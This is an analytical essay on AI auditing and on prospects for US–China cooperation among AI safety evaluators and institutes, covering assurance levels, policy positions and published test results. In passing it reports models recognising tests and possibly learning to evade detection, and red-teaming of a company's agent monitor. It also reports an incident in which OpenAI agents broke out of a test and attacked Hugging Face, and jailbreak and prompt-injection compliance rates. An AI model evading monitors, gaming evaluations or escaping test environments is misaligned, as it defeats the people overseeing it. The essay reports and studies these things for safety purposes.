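# Collaboration between AI auditors and Chinese AI safety organizations

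## What an AI audit is and who would take part

In an AI audit, people from outside an AI company examine whether its systems and practices are as safe and secure as it claims. The idea comes from older trades. Accountants read a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors rely on, and laboratories test food and electrical goods before the public relies on them. AI auditing is still new, and a small number of specialist organizations and government institutes do it, mostly in the United States and Britain and mostly on American models. China also builds advanced models and has its own institutions that study their dangers.

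Whether the two groups could work together depends partly on whether suitable partners exist, whether the law and the two governments would let them work (the official US–China AI dialogue of 2026 bears on this), and whether either side would believe what the other reported. Joint work also costs money and carries risks, so it is worth doing only if auditors learn something from it that they could not learn alone. An exercise that everyone finds easy to approve may teach little, while the audits that would settle the most questions may need access that a company hesitates to give even to auditors in its own country.

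### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. Verification is narrower: it confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a test result or the amount of computing power a company says it used in training. An audit systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper proposes frontier AI auditing, which combines verification with evaluation and depends on deep access to information that the company does not publish. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a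 year behind the state of the art. The definition does not depend on nationality, so it includes a Chinese developer a few months behind the leaders.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solves 30 of 100 hacking exercises, too few for the company to treat the model as dangerous. An outside team could evaluate the model by giving it a set of hacking exercises and counting the successes. It could verify the company's result by obtaining the logs and settings, rerunning a sample of the exercises and confirming the score. Auditors would do both, and would also try to find out whether the company tested the same version that it sells, whether it already uses a stronger model internally, how easily a thief could copy it, and who has the authority to stop a release.

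The extra questions matter because a correct answer about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, the score of 30 may be accurate while an internal model with fewer safeguards scores 70.

Each kind of work has real examples, though they rarely fit one kind exactly. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company made its case about the danger of its models automating research. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. This is close to verification, because outsiders checked an argument the company had made. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grade whole companies,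 and they gave failing grades to one American developer (xAI), one Chinese (DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral). Such gradings are as wide in scope as an audit, but they fall short of an audit because they draw mainly on what companies publish.

Public promises tend to blur these differences. Executives of six American companies signed a document at the White House in September 2026 that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording doesn't specify how deep the work would go.

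### What an outside tester can see

How much an evaluator can establish depends heavily on access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, as any customer can. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its architecture, its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). Outside-the-box access covers company materials other than the model itself, such as training data, source code, internal test results and documentation.

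*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what testers can do with deeper forms of access. A tester with the model's weights can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its outputs, and fine-tune it (train it further) to see what abilities emerge. A tester with the company's documents can examine how the model was developed and aim tests at likely weak points.

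*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. The second reason is now less convincing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Recent models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. METR (2026) found substantial reasoning about the test environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that a future model with a much cleaner record might worry evaluators more, because it may have learned to evade detection. In METR's view, testing before release cannot settle whether a model has learned this, and finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal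 systems.

Testers face different problems with open and closed models. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service or by special arrangement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models are closed. The developer decides how many queries a tester may send, which version answers them, and whether the tester sees the model before the public does. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions since GPT-4, but such access remains at the developer's discretion. Access can also be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute a weaker version under heavy load without telling anyone, or update the model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results.

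The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, study its internals and retrain it without asking permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models that METR ran in partnership with the companies, while the entry for the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen reads "No company involvement".

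That freedom has limits, because the weights don't include what the company's own tests found or who approved the release. The tester of an open-weight model therefore gets white-box access automatically but may get no outside-the-box access. A filter in the company's own app also gives little protection once other people can run the model without it, and the company cannot recall the copies. Brundage and colleagues mostly set open-weight models aside, which leaves a gap for any plan that involves China, since Chinese developers for now tend to release their weights, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

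### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought and output probabilities; the option to switch off some safety filters; a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) would reveal; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
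| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that involves sabotaged monitoring tools or collusion between several parties |
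| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks had never imagined |

After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might be able to report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After an AAL-3 audit, the auditor might be able to report that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

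As of January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that AI audits had reached in practice. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models has been counted among the first audits to reach it. For that review, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

AI companies have since given outside auditors more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions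 in narrow categories fixed in advance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that offer model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation requires them. As part of this work, METR reports, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

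Under the January definitions, these arrangements look like more than AAL-1 but are probably not AAL-3. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, and an auditor who cannot see the architecture does not have full white-box access.

Auditors cannot yet reach the upper levels, partly because they must know that nothing important is missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and someone can disable a safety feature in a moment. To rule this out, auditors would need a reliable account of what all the company's computing power has been doing, and the cryptographic techniques that might provide one are not ready for frontier models. Secrecy is a second obstacle, as it is in arms control, because the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what the company or its government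 most wants to protect. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that lets each party keep its secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Auditors would also have to check continuously, because a company can change its systems daily. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, and marked both dates as uncertain.

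This timetable matters for work between the United States and China because AAL-4, the level that rival governments would most want, is the furthest away. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 to be "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough for a party who assumes that the other will cheat whenever it can, and they name verifying US–China safety agreements as a possible use. They concede that much of their analysis assumes a largely Western setting and does not address the cultural and political difficulties of auditing in China. More modest cooperation, such as comparing methods for testing a published model, needs no assurance level.

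### Who would take part, and in what form

The possible participants are of several kinds, and some organizations belong to more than one.

- Independent evaluators test models that other organizations build. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are examples on the Western side, and Beijing-based Concordia AI evaluates models in China.
- Government institutes include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute; China presents CnAISDA, a network of institutions, as its counterpart abroad.
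- State-backed laboratories matter most on the Chinese side, where Shanghai AI Lab has published a risk framework that mentions third-party auditing.
- Non-profits also work on standards and advocacy, among them AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI and which, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports, campaigns for outside audits.
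- Developers hold the models and records that auditors want to see: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) in China.

These bodies could cooperate closely or loosely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into "coordination", where parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals and pursue them separately, and "collaboration", where they pursue shared goals jointly. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions about AI without undertaking any joint work. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

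In auditing, coordination becomes collaboration roughly when one side has to rely on the other's work. If CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab agreed on how to test a model for hacking ability and each then tested its own country's models, that would be coordination, and neither would have to share anything beyond the method. If they ran the agreed test on the same open-weight model and examined the differences in their results together, that would be collaboration, but it still wouldn't require access to any company's secrets. A mixed team working inside a developer's offices, in an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic, would also be collaboration and would demand far more of everyone involved.

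## The main positions on working together

Most of the public debate about working with China on AI safety concerns talks between governments and involves auditors only indirectly. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. After Xi visited the United States in late September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two sides would hold the next exchange in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Almost everyone in the debate also has a view on American export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

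### Auditors as intermediaries between rivals

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing could reduce the risks of international competition over AI. Competing governments may tolerate weaker safety to move faster, and each may speed up further because it lacks reliable information about the other. If each could confirm that the other was keeping shared safety commitments, both would have less reason to take risks. But they are unlikely to give each other enough access to confirm this. Independent auditors could therefore act as "trusted intermediaries" who look inside the companies and tell both governments whether the companies are following the agreed rules.

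Suppose the US and Chinese governments agreed that no developer would release a model above a certain size without first testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor could examine the records of one company in Hangzhou and another in San Francisco, then tell both governments whether each company had run the tests, without showing either government the other country's records.

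The main premise is that a company or its government would show a private auditor things it would refuse to show a rival state. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for domestic purposes too, partly because spreading authority among them makes politically motivated investigations less likely. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they may be too pessimistic about governments. Mutual inspection of missile facilities has precedents in arms control, and governments might conceivably give each other direct access to some AI systems, or parts of them. They assume governments won't do this so as to prepare for the harder case. If direct inspection did become possible, intermediaries would be convenient but no longer necessary.

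Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that private status is enough. In June the US government sent Anthropic an export control order that restricted access to two of its models by foreign nationals, whether or not they worked for a state. The government has since lifted the restriction on one model, Fable 5, but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that close cooperation between Washington and the leading AI companies reinforces a belief in Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the American national-security state. An American auditor who depends on the same companies for access might face the same suspicion.

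The proposal also needs commitments for auditors to verify, and the two governments have made none that limit AI development. Even with such commitments, the level of assurance suited to a distrustful government is not yet technically feasible. For now, the argument is mainly a reason to develop auditing methods early. It would be much stronger if a Chinese or American developer admitted even one auditor whom the other government accepted, while repeated refusals based on nationality would weaken it.

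### Exchanging methods without negotiating

Several researchers in Washington ask for much less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and describe how they assess and reduce a short list of dangers: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make concessions in exchange for the information. The experts would not discuss chip controls, Chinese access to American models or any pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights. MacCarthy and Schonander had made the same point a week before the May summit in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), writing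 that the purpose should not be to negotiate specific outcomes.

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Under a parallel approach, each country adopts tests and safeguards whether or not the other does the same. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this wise for its own reasons. Their diplomats negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither side's policy depended on the other's.

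Sheehan said at Brookings in October 2026 that the best near-term outcome might be "short of cooperation and more than sort of this unbridled competition", China Daily reported. His examples were close to the daily work of evaluators: assessing the risk of losing control of a model, testing systems that may behave differently once they recognize a test, and building sandboxes (closed test environments) that a capable model cannot escape.

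Such an exchange needs less trust than an agreement because the listener can check a method. If a Chinese laboratory describes a way of writing tests that models rarely recognize as tests, an American evaluator can try it on its own model and lose only a little time if it fails. The evaluator can't check a promise to stop training a dangerous model in the same way. The related weakness of the parallel approach is that an evaluator can learn how the other side could test its models without learning whether it does.

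Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the United States and China should discuss how to look for AI risks but that each should keep its findings to itself. The countries could compare ways of organizing red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses, and discuss when other AI models can replace human attackers. They could also discuss how to run studies that measure how much AI helps people of varying expertise with harmless laboratory tasks. Each country would withhold the specific prompts and biological details.

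Knight and Singer want the two countries to reach common safety baselines, much as Boeing and Airbus compete while following shared safety standards. MacCarthy and Schonander write in the Brookings commentary that the talks should not aim even for shared norms. They propose coordination in the sense used earlier, while Knight and Singer's proposal would become collaboration once experts began writing best practices together.

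Knight and Singer support their hopes with an example from biology. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, foreign scientists and politicians criticized China. Beijing then outlawed unauthorized editing of the human germline and set up a national ethics committee, though no treaty required it to. The case suggests that a government can move towards foreign safety standards for its own reasons, but the change followed a public scandal, and Knight and Singer say the rules match Western ones "at least on paper".

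All of this assumes both governments fear the same dangers enough to want better tests. At the only official talks under Biden, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that this has changed. He points to Shanghai AI Lab's own evaluations for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's. Another delegation without technical staff, from either country, would count against Singer's argument, as would several years of friendly meetings that didn't change how anyone tested.

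### Agreed limits, crisis rules and chip controls

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. The Brookings commentary presents him as wanting agreements that constrain AI development in both countries, but he is more pessimistic in his own essay, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues there that no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He supports a dialogue limited to safety, but its purpose for now would be to build relationships while the United States runs a "maximum pressure" campaign to close the loopholes in its chip controls.

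McGuire argues that China has little reason to accept a limit on AI development, because it would freeze the American lead. In his account, Chinese leaders worry less about terrorists with dangerous models than about falling further behind the United States, which he put about eight months ahead. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" by which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Mark Beall recalls in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that he heard the same belief in Beijing. When he mentioned the slow growth of American–Soviet nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, his counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

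McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its word. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to bring the two sides to agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis did for Washington and Moscow, which signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements within nine months. Or it could widen its lead, which he recommends. He estimates that tighter controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months, because Chinese firms still depend on American computing power and China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in the year he was writing. He reasons that a China that far behind would want limits on American models and would expect superior American systems to catch it if it cheated.

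Two of these steps are open to doubt. China Daily reported in October 2026 that Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models only about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 9 percent in May. Benchmark percentages do not convert into months, and McGuire could fairly answer that nobody has yet tried the full campaign he proposes. The second doubt is that if fear of falling behind drives Chinese policy, as McGuire assumes, a wider gap might make Beijing race harder instead of negotiating.

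Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, takes nearly the opposite view. He told The Wire China that the controls have failed and that the two countries should seek a safety agreement. He thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange. Singer rejects trading chips for safety, but he is much less pessimistic about talks than McGuire.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and partner at the consulting firm DGA Group, is sometimes grouped with McGuire because he too wants more than an exchange of methods. He hopes for a "crisis management mechanism", though he does not expect arms control. Under this mechanism, the governments would define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, and the theft of models and their use by non-state groups. He differs from McGuire over pressure. Domino Theory's *How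 Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes his criticism of an Anthropic policy memo that favoured tighter export controls. Triolo objected that the memo never explained how safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial", and wrote that attributing Chinese progress to illicit extraction and loopholes would make technical dialogue harder. He criticised the strategy and the way its supporters justify it in public, but did not propose giving up the controls.

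Crisis rules require less of each side than limits on development do. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that draws on the agreement under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some use in attending. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says a system for notifying each other of AI incidents requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not prior trust, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

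An obvious objection to the proposed system is that one side may not answer when the other calls. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call to his counterpart during the 2023 spy balloon incident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also told The Straits Times that the system leaves out private companies. This matters because companies run the models and would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong. The governments would also need a shared definition of an incident, which evaluators could help them write. They might have to decide, for instance, whether a model that reaches the internet from a badly configured test has escaped.

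### Exchange or negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that both McGuire and Triolo expect too much of the talks. They would postpone red lines and release restrictions until gradual confidence-building has restored some minimum of trust. A practical reason to keep bargaining out of technical meetings is that officials who see a testing method as a concession have an incentive to withhold it until they get something in return. A useful idea about sandboxes may then have to wait until a dispute about tariffs is settled.

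People who want agreed rules can reply that an exchange leaves everyone free to ignore what they learned. A government that knows how to test for a dangerous ability may still let a company release a model that has it, particularly if it fears the other government will allow such a release first. Parallel action doesn't help when each side would accept a restraint only if it knew the other had too.

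James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at the October event whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of the data that such negotiations need. He considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. His point about data suggests that comparing measurements would have to come first, even if the eventual goal were a binding limit, because two governments can hardly agree to limit a dangerous ability while their experts measure it differently.

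The two camps overlap. MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens, which is a small crisis rule. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested at the same event that the countries begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. At the September summit, the governments agreed to both a dialogue and an incident channel, so the results include something for each camp.

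Asia Society predicts a layered arrangement, with technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight above them and a few narrow confidence-building measures. It expects this to take at least one to two years to emerge. It also says that few people in either country have both the knowledge to evaluate advanced models and the authority to make decisions about them. Experts who meet without officials may have no power to act on what they agree, and officials who meet without experts may agree on terms that nobody knows how to measure.

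An exchange would mostly improve auditing methods, while a negotiated limit would produce claims that someone has to verify, creating demand for auditors whom both governments accept.

### Keeping technical contact to a minimum

Some Americans doubt that the talks should happen. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor after the May summit that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Shortly before, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that formal discussions with China on governing AI had "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The opposition doesn't follow party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to a dialogue if he could see the details,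 and James Lankford, a Republican, supported it.

Blumenthal's concern about theft has grown stronger since he spoke. In September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, that is, to train their own models on the American models' outputs. China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers already distil models that are open to ordinary customers, and a joint test that gave them better access would be another opportunity to do so. American officials would then have to consider whether each shared technique might help a competitor as well as improve safety.

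Critics of engagement also doubt Beijing's good faith. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarizes their argument that Beijing has a long history of deception, from military communication to arms control, and will use the talks as a pretext to complain about export controls. ChinaFile concedes that this may be true but replies that Beijing has become more attentive to AI risks as the technology has advanced. McGuire agrees with much of the critics' assessment and calls any agreement impossible to verify, yet he still supports narrow talks. So even well-founded distrust of Beijing doesn't settle whether to have technical contact.

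One worry is that contact lends credibility to state-controlled bodies. Supporters of contact also report the facts behind this worry. Shanghai AI Lab is state-backed, and the CnAISDA network does not itself test models, although some of its members do. A joint announcement with CAISI, which does test models, could make CnAISDA look more capable than it is. If a Chinese evaluator could not publish a result that embarrassed its government, a foreign partner's name on the joint report would make it look as if the evaluation had found no problem. Chinese institutions could raise the same worry about American ones. Asia Society notes that in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government put a new executive order into effect.

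Both sides cite the Cold War. McGuire observes that the United States and the Soviet Union never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programmes. Knight and Singer point out that American scientists did share information with the Soviet Union about technologies to prevent unauthorized nuclear use. Both statements can be true, because a safeguard against unauthorized use does not make a weapon more powerful. The two sides disagree about whether sharing a method for testing AI models is more like sharing such a safeguard or more like assisting a weapons programme, and the answer may vary by method.

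The case against collaboration rests on the assumption that contact would give away more information than it brought in. Former American officials dispute this in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, arguing that the talks offer Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this benefit, because governments seldom publish what they learn from each other. The case against collaboration would be weaker if evaluators could show that an exchange had improved their tests without revealing anything a rival could use, and much stronger if a technique shared for safety was later used to train a Chinese model.

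### Chinese official and expert views

Chinese officials have said for some time that they want countries to govern AI together. One of the four parts of Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was about safety, and he called on countries to keep AI "always under human control". Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety.

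Beijing also objects to measures that could slow its efforts to catch up. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that safety talks could turn into another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column that Jewish World Review republished. Jake Sullivan, who dealt with Chinese officials as Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" view any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap".

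Chinese scholars who support cooperation differ over what it should involve. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, comes closest to the concerns of auditors. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and thinks the two countries could converge on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and incident reporting. She wants researchers to meet online or in third countries so they can compare methods without endangering their future travel. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. She criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue, which lets Americans set most of it.

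Xiao cites a July incident as one sign of how important international cooperation is. OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and she writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them. The incident is better evidence for the value of published models than for the value of joint work, because using an open model doesn't require any cooperation from its maker.

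Sun Chenghao, who works at the same centre, wants to go beyond technical exchange. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that he would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and turn it into detailed operational rules with agreed red lines. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he also asked the governments to name responsible departments and specify which incidents require notification. On these points, his position is closer to Triolo's than to MacCarthy and Schonander's.

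Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai attaches more conditions. She supports mutual exchange on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. This is directly relevant to auditing because a mostly Western group designed the AI Assurance Levels. If American auditors brought the scale to China as a finished product, they would be asking for what Cai rejects, but inviting Chinese organizations to revise it with them might meet her demand for reciprocity.

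Cai also insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers and must include developing countries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, focuses instead on China and the United States, which it considers the only countries with the capacity and resources to bring others towards an effective framework.

Chinese reactions to American calls for a slowdown show how closely safety and rivalry are linked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators and give them continuing access to training, and that checkpoints take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. In his September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world. According to a Fudan University commentary on a policy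 essay by Amodei, his proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. That is a fair reason to examine them carefully, but they could still reduce risk. It is better to judge them by whether Anthropic would accept the same limits itself, and it has at least admitted METR's researchers to its offices.

China has not adopted the idea of embedded evaluators. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express (*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*) that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and calls for developers to validate safety during training. The framework is only guidance. Binding Chinese rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Amodei's proposal is not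 American law either, so neither country currently requires developers to admit the kind of auditor that deep joint work would need.

Chinese researchers also argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system itself. Asia Society warns that people in Washington easily read this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Yet Western auditors make the same argument to American companies. Chinese calls for joint governance would therefore be more persuasive if a Chinese developer offered foreign evaluators the internal records and unreleased models that Chinese researchers want from American ones. The charge that American safety measures are meant to contain China would be weaker if those measures restrained American companies as much as Chinese ones.

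### Factual questions on which the positions part

| Question | A "yes" would favour | A "no" would favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would a company or its government show a foreign private auditor what it would not show a rival state? | Auditors as intermediaries | Exchange of methods, which needs no such access |
| Could outsiders detect cheating on an agreed limit? | Intermediaries and negotiated limits | Exchange without negotiation |
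| Do testing methods help a rival build stronger or more dangerous models? | Little or no technical contact | Exchange of methods |
| Would tighter chip controls widen the American lead and make Beijing readier to accept limits? | McGuire's "maximum pressure" | Triolo's warning against it, and Xiao's request for restraint before talks |
| Can evaluators in both countries publish results that their own governments or companies dislike? | Joint testing with joint reports | Little contact, or exchange of methods that each side can check for itself |
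| Would agreed safety measures bind American developers as tightly as Chinese ones? | Chinese supporters of joint governance | Chinese critics who expect containment |

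## What each side can already test without the other

American and British evaluators can test most leading Chinese models without asking anyone in China, because the developers publish the weights. Chinese organizations also test American models, in whatever form the developers offer them. Collaboration would bring expense and risk for little return if this separate testing already answered the important questions, and the evaluations published since September 2025 show that it answers many of them.

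### American and British tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their work. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

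Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed American dominance. His framing gives Chinese readers a reason to distrust the numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong. Outsiders cannot rerun the whole evaluation because some of the benchmarks are private.

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40 percent, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark. CAISI called Kimi's progress over V3.1 modest, particularly in hacking. That fits the Cybench result but seems inconsistent with CAISI's other hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5 to V3.1's 36.7. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned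 in Chinese and about 7 percent in English.

By the spring of 2026, CAISI was expressing such comparisons as a lag in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks against GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single score for each model, CAISI used a method from school exam scoring. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed a little over 90 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro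 solves half the time.

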